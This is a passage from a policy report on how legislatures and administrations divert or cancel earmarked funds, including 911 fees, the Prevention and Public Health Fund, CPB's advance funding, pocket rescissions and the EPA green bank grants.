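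The farmers' funds met none of these conditions. The laws behind them said the money was for research and marketing, but the court read this as an instruction to the councils that spend it, not a limit on the legislature. The farmers also argued that the state was only a trustee of the money. The court answered that when Arizona's legislature means to create a trust, it says so. It had not done so here, and no law guaranteed any particular grower a benefit.

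The growers arguably had a better moral claim than the children's board, since they had paid to promote their own crops, while smokers had paid for the board's programs. This made no legal difference, because the outcome depended on who had created the fund.

### 911 fees and the federal penalty

Congress has also tried to check the diversion of the monthly fees that phone customers in most states pay for 911 call centers. A 2008 law requires the Federal Communications Commission to report every year on which states spend the fees on something else. For 2019, the commission reported that five states had diverted a little over $200 million, most of it in New York and New Jersey.

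Publicity was the main sanction for diverting 911 fees. States that diverted them also could not get federal 911 grants, but the grants were too small to be much of a deterrent. In 2019 federal agencies divided about $109 million among 34 states and two tribal nations, an average of roughly $3 million each. New Jersey alone was collecting more than $120 million a year in 911 fees and spending most of it on other parts of its budget.

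In December 2020 Congress toughened the law slightly by telling the commission to define the proper uses of 911 fees. The commission's 2021 rules allow spending on call center equipment and staff, but not transfers to the general fund or equipment for police or firefighters that does not directly support 911 service. States had previously been able to rely on their own definitions, so the rules closed off some evasions. Under the new penalty, officials from a state that knowingly diverts its fees may not sit on the commission's advisory committees, but the commission can't fine the state or make it repay the money.

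The first counts after the law suggest that it did little to reduce the amount diverted. Fewer states were diverting money in 2021, but New York and New Jersey stayed on the list and the total was again close to $200 million. Being publicly listed seems to have more effect on states with less money at stake, though even their changes may be partly relabeling. Rhode Island, which had been on the list for years, split its phone charge in two in 2019. One part now goes to a restricted account for 911, and the state can spend the other, called a first responder surcharge, more freely.

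## The US Prevention and Public Health Fund

The Prevention and Public Health Fund has lost billions of dollars since 2012, mostly because Congress lowered the amounts that a permanent law had set for later years. Congress took this money before it reached the fund, whereas states usually took earmarked money afterward.

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, created the fund. Public health advocates had wanted money for prevention that did not depend on a yearly vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). A Senate committee proposed $80 billion over ten years. A House bill would have set up a trust that still needed yearly appropriations. The final law provided a permanent appropriation but much less money, about $15 billion over the first ten years. The appropriation started at $500 million in fiscal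 2010 and was to rise to $2 billion a year from 2015 on.

The fund's money comes from the general treasury rather than a dedicated tax or fee, so it has no payers who could sue over a diversion as Wisconsin's doctors did.

The law contains a rule against substitution. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 300u–11*, the health secretary must use the fund "to increase funding, over the fiscal year 2008 level," for prevention and public health programs. The rule is weak, and inflation weakens it further every year. If a vaccination program had $100 million in 2008, Congress could cut its ordinary funding to $60 million, add $45 million from the fund, and still leave it $5 million above the 2008 level.

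### Five cuts in eleven years

Congress first cut the fund when it was less than two years old. The amounts below come from comparing the schedule before and after each law:

| Law enacted | Cut in promised appropriations | Main items in the law that needed funding | First year at the full $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 (original) | none | none | 2015 |
| February 2012 | $6.25 billion | Payroll tax cut, unemployment benefits, Medicare doctors' fees | 2022 |
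| December 2016 | $3.5 billion | Medical research, opioid treatment grants | 2025 |
| December 2017 | $0.75 billion | Children's health insurance and community health centers, for a few months | 2025 |
| February 2018 | $1.35 billion | Longer extensions of the same health programs | 2028 |
| December 2022 | $1.1 billion | Health care for September 11 responders and survivors | 2030 |

The five cuts add up to $12.95 billion, or 37 percent of the $35 billion that the original law promised through 2029.

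The Congressional Research Service notes that in most of these laws, the cut appeared in a part that dealt with offsets or savings. Such laws usually pool their savings, so the fund's loss can rarely be matched to a particular program.

The Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012 made the largest cut. *Promoting Prevention Through the Affordable Care Act*, an article on workplace wellness, put the loss at $5 billion over ten years, not $6.25 billion. The figures probably differ because official cost estimates count money when the Treasury pays it out, and agencies pay out many grants over several years. Some of the lost appropriations would have been paid out only after the ten years ended.

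The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 increased funding for medical research, partly by taking money from the Prevention and Public Health Fund. A year later, Congress took another $750 million from the fund in a stopgap spending law to help keep children's health insurance and community health centers running.

Seven weeks later, Congress changed the schedule again. The February 2018 law gave the fund an extra $400 million for 2019 to 2021 but took $1.75 billion from 2022 and later years, for which no one had yet written a budget.

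The fifth cut, often dated 2023 because it was part of that year's spending law, comes closest to a direct exchange of the fund's money for another program's. Section 7701 lowered the fund's appropriation by $275 million in each of four years, 2026 to 2029, for a total of $1.1 billion. The same section created a supplemental fund for the World Trade Center Health Program, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *§ 300mm–63. Special Fund*. A budget record in OpenOMB's *World Trade Center Health Program Supplemental Fund* (2023) lists the new fund at $1 billion. The shared section and similar amounts make it very likely that the cut paid for the new fund, though the text does not state this.

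Congress may not have needed the prevention money to treat people who breathed the dust at Ground Zero. CBO, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, calculated that the parts of the spending law that included this exchange would together reduce deficits by $3.9 billion over ten years. Without the cut to the fund, they would still have reduced deficits by more than $2.5 billion. But legislators often want each piece of a large bill to pay for itself, and a program with no offset of its own might have been left out of the law.

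### Why the fund made a good offset

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act measures a new law against a forecast of spending under existing laws. That forecast includes permanent appropriations for every future year. In early 2012, for example, it included $2 billion for the fund in fiscal 2021, although no agency had a plan for the money. When Congress lowered that amount to $1.5 billion, it could use the $500 million saving to offset the cost of something else.

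Congress cannot count future cuts to ordinary annual funding as savings in this way. The *2022 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2023) describes two running scorecards that add up the budget effects of new laws, one over five years and one over ten. If Congress decided today to spend $500 million less on ordinary CDC programs in 2031, the scorecards would not change, because no law has yet provided that money.

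The cuts were also politically easy to make. Those in the 2016 law were not due to start until fiscal 2018, and those in the 2022 law not until fiscal 2026, so no health department had to lay anyone off immediately because of them. Each time, Congress also kept the $2 billion in the law but postponed it. The full amount was five years away in 2010 and still more than six years away after the 2022 law.

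*The Institute of Medicine's New Report on Living Well With Chronic Illness*, an article from about the time of the first cut, warned that the fund was vulnerable to attempts to balance the federal budget. The workplace wellness article reported a worry that the money would make up for cuts in existing health programs instead of paying for new prevention.

### What reached the agencies

The Congressional Research Service lists the original schedule, the amounts in current law and the final transfers to health agencies for every year through 2023. Grouped and added up, in millions of dollars, they look like this:

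| Fiscal years | Original schedule | After the amendments | Final transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 2013–2014 | 2,750 | 2,000 | 1,877 |
| 2015–2017 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,790 |
| 2018–2019 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 1,685 |
| 2020–2021 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 1,790 |
| 2022–2023 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,886 |
| Total | 23,000 | 12,950 | 12,278 |

Agencies therefore received 53 percent of the amount set in the 2010 law. The fund got its full original amount for only three years, all before the first cut took effect.

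The amendments account for $10.05 billion of the $10.72 billion shortfall. The other $670 million or so was lost to sequestration, an automatic percentage cut that has applied to many mandatory programs since 2013. It takes between 5 and 8 percent of the fund each year without a new vote in Congress.

None of this adjusts for inflation, so the real shortfall was larger.

### Insurance enrollment as prevention

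The $12.3 billion also includes $454 million for helping people enroll in the Affordable Care Act's new insurance marketplaces, a use most of the fund's supporters had not expected. Until 2013 the health secretary decided how to divide the fund's money. In fiscal 2013 the secretary gave almost half of it to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid for this enrollment work, ahead of the marketplaces' planned opening in October 2013. The CDC's share of the fund fell from $809 million to $463 million in one year.

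The department defended this in its yearly report to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The department argued that insured people are more likely to get mammograms and other screenings, have a regular doctor and keep conditions such as high blood pressure under control, so helping people get coverage "aligns with the purpose of the Prevention Fund."

The text of the law supported the department more than its critics allowed. One of the uses it names is an education campaign about preventive benefits, and the next section of the U.S. Code requires that campaign to explain the preventive services that marketplace plans cover. But telling people that their plan covers a colonoscopy is a much smaller job than enrolling them in one. If prevention includes anything that leads to better health, it includes most of medicine, and the earmark excludes very little. The department's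 reading of "prevention" also looked convenient, because the department was using the money to launch the administration's most important program. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected.

Leaving out the $454 million, the agencies received $11.8 billion for more conventional public health work, or 51 percent of the original promise.

Some members of Congress had already complained about the secretary's freedom to choose how to spend the money. They criticized, among other things, a grant program that had paid for projects such as better sidewalks and support for local farmers. Starting in fiscal 2014, Congress divided the money itself, through tables that accompany the yearly health spending law, and prohibited further transfers. It ended that grant program and kept most of the others.

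This has kept later secretaries from repeating the 2013 transfer, but it also brought the fund back into the yearly appropriations process its founders had wanted to avoid. The law still guarantees an amount, but the appropriations committees decide which programs receive it. They also set those programs' ordinary budgets, so they can easily put fund money into a program and move its ordinary money elsewhere.

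### Did the fund increase spending on public health?

The Congressional Research Service tested for this kind of substitution at the CDC, which received 87 percent of the fund's transfers through 2023. It added up the CDC's money for core public health programs from all sources, including the fund, for each year from 2005 to 2023 and converted the totals to 2023 dollars. It left out emergency money, such as the large sums for COVID-19, and programs that mainly buy health services, such as vaccines for poor children.

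The CDC's funding was $9.45 billion in 2009, the year before the fund began, and $9.62 billion in 2010. From 2011 through 2023 it never exceeded the 2010 level, although the fund supplied 7.3 to 12.7 percent of it each year. By this measure, the law did not produce the "expanded and sustained" investment it promised.

The total for 2023 was about $9.3 billion, judging by the service's later figures. The fund provided $903 million of this, and other sources provided about $8.4 billion. Funding from other sources had fallen by roughly $1.1 billion in real terms since 2009, and the fund had made up most of the loss.

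This pattern is consistent with substitution but does not prove it. In 2011 Congress capped yearly appropriations as part of a deal to raise the debt ceiling, and many agencies with no special fund also lost money. Without the fund, the CDC might have had only $8.4 billion in 2023, or Congress might have found the whole $9.3 billion elsewhere. Which is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the CDC's budget alone. A comparison with similar agencies that had no such fund would help, but the service did not make one.

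Two more recent increases provide a better test of whether fund money normally adds to the CDC's budget. The fund's appropriation rose by $300 million in fiscal 2024 and by $225 million in 2026, on dates Congress had set years earlier, so the increases were not a response to the CDC's needs in those years. If the money did add to the CDC's budget, the total should have jumped both times.

In 2024 the CDC received $283 million more from the fund, but its total for core programs fell slightly. Most of the new money went to the immunization program. In 2023 that program got $419 million from the fund, or 61 percent of its budget, which implies a total of a little under $700 million. *An Ounce of Prevention (and Public Health Fund) Is Worth a Pound* (Murphy 2025), an article for the association of state health officials, shows the program getting $682 million in 2024, all of it from the fund.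 The program's total had hardly changed because the fund's money had replaced its ordinary funding.

The same thing happened in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), these were the changes, in millions of dollars:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the fund | 1,186 | 1,398 | +212 |
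| Ordinary yearly appropriations | 7,938 | 7,706 | −232 |
| Transfer from other health agencies | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| CDC total for core programs | 9,167 | 9,148 | −19 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Chronic disease programs received $208 million more from the fund, but their total budget fell by about $1 million.

The ordinary appropriation fell by almost exactly as much as the fund rose, which would be a considerable coincidence if the cut would have happened anyway. Money was tight in both years, however, and an appropriator could fairly argue that the fund saved the CDC from deeper cuts. That is plausible for 2026, when the administration wanted to cut much more.

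### The fund in 2026

Replacing ordinary money with fund money seems to have helped protect the fund. In its first years, some of its money went to new and experimental programs, which had few defenders. Now it pays for vaccination, lead poisoning prevention and a $160 million block grant to states, so a cut would soon affect state health budgets. When a Senate health bill proposed taking more from the fund in 2023, 111 health organizations objected that states had long relied on these programs. In a later letter published by AAVMC, the association of veterinary medical colleges, 200 organizations opposed cutting or abolishing the fund through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Congress has not cut the fund's schedule since December 2022.

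Sequestration reduced the fund's $1.525 billion appropriation for fiscal 2026 by $87 million. The CDC got nearly all of the rest, enough to cover 15 percent of its core public health programs. Under current law, the appropriation stays at $1.525 billion in 2027, rises to $1.725 billion in 2028 and reaches $2 billion in 2030. A House bill proposed raising it to $2 billion in 2026, but Congress kept the lower figure.

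President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would abolish the fund. It would also end most of the CDC's chronic disease work outside cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and move several other CDC programs to a new agency, the Administration for a Healthy America. The CDC would have $5.485 billion for core programs. The Congressional Research Service puts the reduction at about 18 percent after accounting for the moves.

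Because the appropriation is permanent, the president cannot end it by leaving it out of a budget. Congress would have to pass a law, and it has shown little interest in the administration's health plans. In the newsletter post *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, emergency physician Faust (2026) reports that Congress rejected the reorganization in 2025 and was clearly going to reject it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own health spending bill in November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

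Even a guaranteed appropriation can go unspent. By May 13, 2026, the administration had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. Those grants came from all funding sources, including emergency money, so the fund's share may be small. Congress responded to events at the agency in the 2026 spending law, which made Congress's detailed budget tables for the CDC legally binding and required the department to give three days' notice before ending a grant.

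The fund also remains a tempting offset. Current law provides it with about $19 billion from fiscal 2027 through 2036, nearly three-quarters of it after 2029, when the annual appropriation is finally supposed to reach $2 billion.

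## Public broadcasting's advance funding and the use of rescissions

Congress made most of its cuts to the prevention fund years before the money was due to be spent. But in July 2025 it canceled money that public broadcasters expected to start receiving that October. Congress had approved this money early to protect it.

In 1967, Congress authorized the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that would pass federal money to local television and radio stations. The idea came from the Carnegie Commission, a panel set up by a private foundation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026), the panel wanted to fund CPB with a tax on television sales because this income would be predictable and would not depend on yearly votes. Congress did not adopt the tax and instead funded CPB through ordinary spending bills.

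In 1972 President Nixon, who thought public television was biased against him, vetoed a bill to authorize two more years of funding. After he left office, Congress passed the Public Broadcasting Financing Act of 1975, which authorized five years of funding at once, and it began voting CPB's money two years ahead. This gave stations time to plan programs, which can take years to make, and some political protection. A senator angry about a documentary could still try to cut CPB's budget, but the cut would normally take effect two years later, perhaps under a different Congress.

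Congress could still cancel advance funding, and in 1995 it canceled some of the money it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). But it did so through an ordinary bill and left most of the money in place.

### How Congress canceled $1.1 billion

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 offers a faster route. Congress passed it after Nixon refused to spend appropriated money, a practice known as impoundment. When the president sends Congress a request to cancel funding, called a "special message," agencies may withhold the money for 45 days. In that time Congress can pass a bill canceling some or all of it, under rules that limit Senate debate. If Congress does not, the president may not propose canceling the same money again.

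President Trump's request to cancel $9.4 billion reached Congress on June 3, 2025, which made July 18 the deadline. Most of the money was foreign aid, but the request also included all of CPB's funding for fiscal 2026 and 2027, $535 million a year. The Senate dropped a $400 million cut to an AIDS program and passed the rest 51 to 48, with two Republicans and the Democrats voting no. The House agreed on the last day, and Trump signed the Rescissions Act of 2025 on July 24. Presidents have proposed more than 1,300 rescissions since 1974, but this was the first time since 1992 that a president had used the Impoundment Control Act to get a bill passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

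### Sixty votes to spend, a majority to cancel

A rescission bill under the 1974 act needs only a majority in the Senate because the act limits debate, whereas a spending bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate.

CPB's money for 2027 was part of a spending law that Trump signed in March 2025. Republican leaders needed votes from the Democratic caucus to end Senate debate on the bill, and ten senators in that caucus voted to do so. Four months later, 51 Republican senators voted to cancel the CPB money without needing any votes from the Democratic caucus.

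This makes budget bargains less valuable to the minority party. Its senators might vote for a bill they dislike because it funds a program they care about, and the majority could later cancel that program and keep everything else. Senators who expect this have less reason to vote for such bills, so frequent use of the procedure would probably make spending bills harder to pass.

Still, both chambers passed the Rescissions Act and the president signed it, which is all the Constitution requires of a law. The 60-vote threshold is the Senate's own rule, and Congress made an exception to it for rescission bills in 1974. Public broadcasting's supporters lost a vote on whether to keep funding it, though their opponents needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while approving the money had been subject to the 60-vote threshold.

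Funding CPB two years ahead protected it against a Congress that failed to act, but not against one with a majority willing to cancel the money. It also allowed that majority to cancel two years of funding in one vote. If the cancellation had needed 60 votes in the Senate, it would almost certainly have failed, and CPB would have had money until September 2027. Without advance funding, CPB would have had no money after September 2025 even without the cancellation, because appropriators in both chambers declined to include it in their 2026 bills.

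### The end of the corporation

On August 1, 2025, a week after Trump signed the law, CPB announced that it would wind down. On January 5, 2026, its board voted to dissolve it. Private donors had sometimes given CPB money, but not nearly enough to keep it running.

The Congressional Research Service reports that CPB's station grants provided 10.6 percent of public television's revenue and 6.0 percent of public radio's in fiscal 2024. Some rural stations relied on them for a much larger share. Stations have since cut staff and programs, and some have announced plans to close. The national networks, PBS and NPR, are still operating, but with smaller budgets. The 1967 law remains in force, so Congress could revive CPB, but it would have to rebuild the organization as well as fund it.

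CPB was legally private, as was ClearWay Minnesota, the nonprofit that kept its tobacco money when the legislature emptied the state's own endowments. But ClearWay's money already belonged to it under a court judgment, while CPB's was still in the Treasury.

The television tax might have protected CPB a little better. Repealing it would have needed 60 Senate votes or a place in a reconciliation bill, which Congress can use only occasionally. But if the law had let CPB spend the tax revenue only as Congress released it, a president could have proposed rescinding any unspent balance in the same way.

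### Letting money expire

The Rescissions Act at least went through Congress. A month after signing it, Trump tried a method that did not need Congress's agreement. On August 28, 2025 he sent another special message, asking Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid that would expire at the end of September. The White House openly called this a pocket rescission. The dates show how it worked:

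| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | An appeals court lifts part of an order to release foreign aid; hours later, Trump sends his message |
| September 3 | A district judge orders the government to commit $10 billion of expiring aid, including the money in the message |
| September 9 | Chief Justice Roberts temporarily pauses the order for the money in the message |
| September 26 | The Supreme Court lets the government keep withholding that money while the case continues |
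| September 30 | The last day on which agencies can commit the money |
| October 12 | The 45 days run out |

The administration withheld the money for the 33 days left before it expired. By the time the act would have forced its release, agencies could no longer use it to sign new grants. They can spend expired money for another five years, but only to pay bills they have already incurred.

A president who wants to do this has to wait until the middle of August, because the 45 days after an earlier message would end before the fiscal year does. But the act counts only days when Congress is in "continuous session," which excludes days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days to a set date. Congress now avoids such breaks by holding brief sessions during its recesses, usually without doing any business.

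Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, calls the 2025 pocket rescission the first in nearly 50 years. In 1975, $10 million for antipoverty programs expired while President Ford's request to cancel it was pending. The same thing happened in 1977 to $21 million of military credit for foreign governments that President Carter wanted to cancel. These are weak precedents for a message timed to leave Congress too few days, because Ford sent his message on July 25 and Carter sent his on July 19, more than two months before the money expired. The 45 days would have ended in early September if Congress had stayed in session, but under the older rules about recesses, the long August recess stopped the clock. Congress also agreed to Carter's cut in November 1977.

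### Three readings of one sentence

The legal dispute is mostly about one sentence in section 1012(b) of the act, under which money listed in a special message "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress passes a rescission bill within the 45 days.

Suppose a housing program has $20 million that expires on September 30, and its staff need three weeks to sign the grants. The president's message arrives on September 1. GAO would let the program hold the money until about September 9, when staff would have to start work on the grants. The White House budget office (OMB) would let the program hold the money until October 16, after the money had expired. The district judge in the foreign aid case appeared to think the program could not hold the money at all unless Congress voted to cancel it.

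GAO argues that the sentence requires the money to be released while it is still usable, and that the only exception is when Congress cancels it. GAO also compares pocket rescissions to the line-item veto, a power to strike individual items from a spending law. Congress gave presidents this power in 1996, but the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional two years later because it let a president in effect repeal part of a law without Congress.

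OMB's best argument rests on a difference between the rules for deferrals and rescissions. A president may propose a deferral, which delays spending without canceling it, but section 1013 expressly bars deferrals from lasting past the end of the fiscal year. The section on rescissions has no such limit. OMB infers that Congress considered the end of the year and chose to restrict only deferrals. The second part of the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) sets out both positions and adds that the administration regards the money as lapsing through the ordinary operation of law, not through repeal.

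The two sections do differ, but GAO's reading makes more sense of the act as a whole. Congress wrote it to stop presidents from refusing to spend appropriated money. Under OMB's reading, a president could send a letter every August and cancel a large share of whatever remained unspent. This would be a stronger power than a veto, which two-thirds of each chamber can override. The administration has even claimed that a vote against a pocket rescission would not stop it, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. The Center is a think tank that strongly opposes the practice.

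The district judge's reading is harder to defend because it would remove a withholding power that both GAO and OMB accept and that presidents of both parties have used.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court's order of September 26, 2025 settled much less than its outcome suggests. In a case brought by nonprofits that receive foreign aid grants, the Court granted the government's request to withhold the money during its appeal, with three justices dissenting.

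In the unsigned order, the justices gave two main reasons. First, the government had shown enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from suing to enforce these appropriations under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. Second, the likely harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the nonprofits. The justices added that this was a preliminary view, not a final ruling on the merits.

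They did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. Their order applied only to money in the August message, about $4 billion of which was at issue in the case, and left the lower court's order in place for the rest of the $10 billion. Although temporary, the order effectively gave the administration what it wanted, because the money it covered expired four days later. Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in the appeals court a year later.

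If private groups cannot sue, enforcement depends on GAO. The Impoundment Control Act lets GAO's head, the comptroller general, sue the administration, but GAO did not do so in 2025. The appeals court first wrote that only the comptroller general could sue over impoundments, then removed that statement from its opinion. The revised opinion bars private groups from using the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the Impoundment Control Act, but leaves open whether they can use it to enforce the spending laws themselves. The Supreme Court's preliminary view was that they cannot.

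### The $810 million of 2026

On September 25, 2026, Trump sent Congress a message covering about $810 million in 11 accounts. The money would expire in five days, and the House was away until after the November election. *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that $567 million of the money was for refugee resettlement. Much of the rest was for programs that served immigrants and minorities or dealt with climate change.

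GAO responded within four days with a letter to congressional leaders, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, in which its general counsel concluded that the administration could not withhold the money past September 30. The act itself requires the comptroller general to wait 25 days before suing. Only five days remained before the money expired, so GAO could not have sued in time.

California, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico and Oregon sued in San Francisco on September 30, the day the money was due to expire. According to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026), they argued that the cancellation violated federal spending law, the 1974 act and the Constitution. Law360's *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds* reports that they called it "tantamount to theft." An association of education grant recipients sued in Washington over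 $24.9 million for migrant students and others from immigrant families.

A suit by the National Urban League and nine other housing groups moved fastest. The groups had applied for or expected grants to advise home buyers and people facing foreclosure. Trump's message covered $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had appropriated for the program, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

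The housing groups also claim that the administration canceled the money because it disliked their views, which would violate their right to free speech. This claim may avoid the problem that defeated the foreign aid groups. The appeals court had treated those groups' constitutional claim as a dispute about statutes, which private parties might have no right to bring, but a free speech claim does not depend on the Impoundment Control Act. The White House may have helped the plaintiffs by calling one of them, Housing Action Illinois, "a radical left NGO" in its news release about the cuts, as Miller reports in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*.

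Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended that night's deadline for the housing money. She was not yet ready to grant or refuse the broader relief the groups wanted, according to *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026). Her order did not require the government to award the grants and covered only about 7 percent of the $810 million.

The legal point could matter more than the amount. If a judge can keep the money available until the 45 days are over, the administration loses its authority to withhold it, even under its own reading of the act. For the September 2026 message, the 45 days ended on November 9. The government objected that courts cannot override deadlines set by Congress, so whether they can may become as important a question as who can sue.

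One of the Supreme Court's reasons for siding with the administration also doesn't apply to the 2026 cases, since refugee services in California and housing advice in Illinois have little to do with foreign affairs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points to another difference. In 2025 the government's lawyers argued that private suits would disrupt a "complex scheme of interbranch dialogue" between the president and Congress. That argument is difficult to repeat now that the administration has given Congress five days' notice while one chamber was away.

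### What Congress could change

Senators from both parties objected to the 2026 message. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said he agreed with some of the cuts but expected the courts to make the final decision, Freking reports. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska who had voted against the Rescissions Act, thought Congress should not rely on judges to protect its power over spending, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026).

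The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could close the gap by banning special messages late in the fiscal year or by requiring agencies to release the money early enough to use it. Congress could also direct agencies to record money in a pending request as already committed, so that it would not expire. It could shorten GAO's 25-day wait or state clearly that private parties may sue. Any of these changes would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Legislators could put them in a spending bill that the president does not want to veto, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* urges them to do so.

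These changes would not protect a program in CPB's position, because a majority of Congress wanted to cancel CPB's funding. To protect one, Congress would have to repeal the 1974 act's limit on Senate debate, or at least exempt advance appropriations from it.

### Which money is exposed

Both methods apply to money that the government has not yet obligated. Beyond that, they reach different kinds of money:

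| Unobligated money | Can a majority in Congress rescind it under the 1974 act? | Could a president let it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Expires this September, and the agency chooses the recipients | Yes | Yes, if OMB's reading is right |
| Voted in advance for a later year | Yes | Only in its last weeks |
| Has no expiry date | Yes | No |
| Goes to recipients under a formula that the law requires the agency to follow | Yes | No |

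Money with no expiry date remains usable after the 45 days end. Formula grants, which Congress divides among states by population or a similar rule, are also safe from a pocket rescission. Courts have held that the act does not override the laws requiring agencies to spend this money. GAO thinks the same protection covers the local projects that members of Congress add to spending bills. A program whose staff choose among applicants, like the one for housing advice, does not have this protection.

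A rescission bill needs a majority in both chambers, so a program is fairly safe from one while either chamber supports it. A pocket rescission, if the courts allow it, needs only a president who opposes the program and an agency that has not signed its grants by mid-August. An agency can therefore protect a program by signing grants early in the year, but the president appoints the agency's leaders. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities accuses the administration of withholding the 2026 money for months before sending the message. The housing groups also allege that officials delayed their grants, leaving nearly all of the program's money uncommitted in the last week of the year.

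## Federal money moved outside government: the green bank grants and Natcast

Public broadcasting lost money that was still in the Treasury. A rescission can cancel only money that an agency has not yet obligated, so a government that wants to protect a program has good reason to sign grants early and move the money outside government. Before it left office, the Biden administration did this with $20 billion for clean energy and signed an agreement for up to $7.4 billion for semiconductor research. The Trump administration tried to take back both.

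An agency usually pays a signed grant in stages, as the recipient incurs costs. For example, a university with a $5 million grant might have received $2 million, with the other $3 million still in the Treasury. That $3 million is safe from a rescission, but the agency can announce that it has terminated the grant and stop paying, and the university then has to sue.

### Twenty billion dollars at Citibank

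The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $27 billion for a Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, often called the green bank. EPA had until September 30, 2024 to commit the money set aside for nonprofits. It awarded $20 billion to eight organizations that would finance clean energy projects, according to Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*. Courthouse News reported that Climate United got the most, $6.97 billion, and that Coalition for Green Capital got $5 billion and Power Forward $2 billion.

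EPA paid the grant money in advance into accounts at Citibank, which held it for the grantees but also served as the government's financial agent. This put the money outside the Treasury, but a new administration needed only one bank's cooperation to stop it. Musto reported in *Appeals court allows Trump administration to end the ‘climate bank’* that the money has been stuck in those accounts since February 2025. On March 11 EPA sent the grantees termination notices that cited possible fraud and waste, problems with the award process, and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities."

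The Trump administration complained more broadly that the Biden administration had awarded grants in this period haphazardly, with little oversight and sometimes to political allies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full DC Circuit to Rehear Greenhouse Gas Reduction Grants Case* (2025). EPA also argued that routing the green bank money through Citibank was improper, according to Washington Examiner's *EPA and climate groups battle in court over canceled $20 billion*.

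The concern about oversight is reasonable because the eight grants averaged $2.5 billion, and an agency that has paid out a whole grant in advance cannot control the recipient by withholding later payments. But EPA did not support its most serious charge, which was fraud. When Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence, the agency provided none and turned to more general concerns about oversight, according to Phillis (2026), in *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*.

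The grantees sued, and the case has moved back and forth ever since:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Chutkan bars EPA from carrying out the terminations and orders Citibank to release money |
| April 16, 2025 | The appeals court pauses the part of her order about releasing money |
| July 2025 | Congress repeals the section of law that created the fund |
| September 2, 2025 | Three appeals judges cancel Chutkan's order, 2 to 1 |
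| December 17, 2025 | The full appeals court sets aside that ruling and agrees to rehear the case |
| August 4, 2026 | The full court upholds Chutkan's order |
| November 2, 2026 | EPA and Citibank ask the Supreme Court to take the case |

Chutkan's order is a preliminary injunction, which protects the grantees while the case continues but does not decide who is right. The grantees have won most of these rulings but still cannot use the money. The appeals court put its August ruling on hold so that EPA could go to the Supreme Court, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the justices had not decided by December 3, 2026, whether to hear the case. The government says $16 billion is now at stake.

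One grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn part of its money before the April 2025 pause took effect. In October 2026 the full court confirmed that the pause did not apply to those funds, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* Withdrawing the money from the Citibank account therefore protected it better in practice than the original payment into the account had.

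### What Congress repealed

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending law of 2025, repealed the green bank section and rescinded the "unobligated balances." EPA had already obligated the $20 billion, so the rescission did not cover it. But the government argued that the repeal freed EPA to end the grants, because the agency "cannot violate a statute that no longer exists."

The grantees replied that Congress had deliberately left signed grants alone. The wording favors them, because Congress would have had little reason to rescind only unobligated money if it had wanted all the money back. The government's reading is still plausible, because Congress did not need to repeal the section to stop new nonprofit grants or recover unobligated money. EPA's deadline for making those grants had passed nine months earlier, and a rescission alone would have recovered what was left.

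The full D.C. Circuit split on this question in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), which it decided in a short judgment without a full opinion. Six of the ten judges agreed that EPA had probably broken the 2022 law by trying to "claw back funds already disbursed" purely because it disagreed with the policy. Five of those six thought the law still protected money grantees had received before the repeal.

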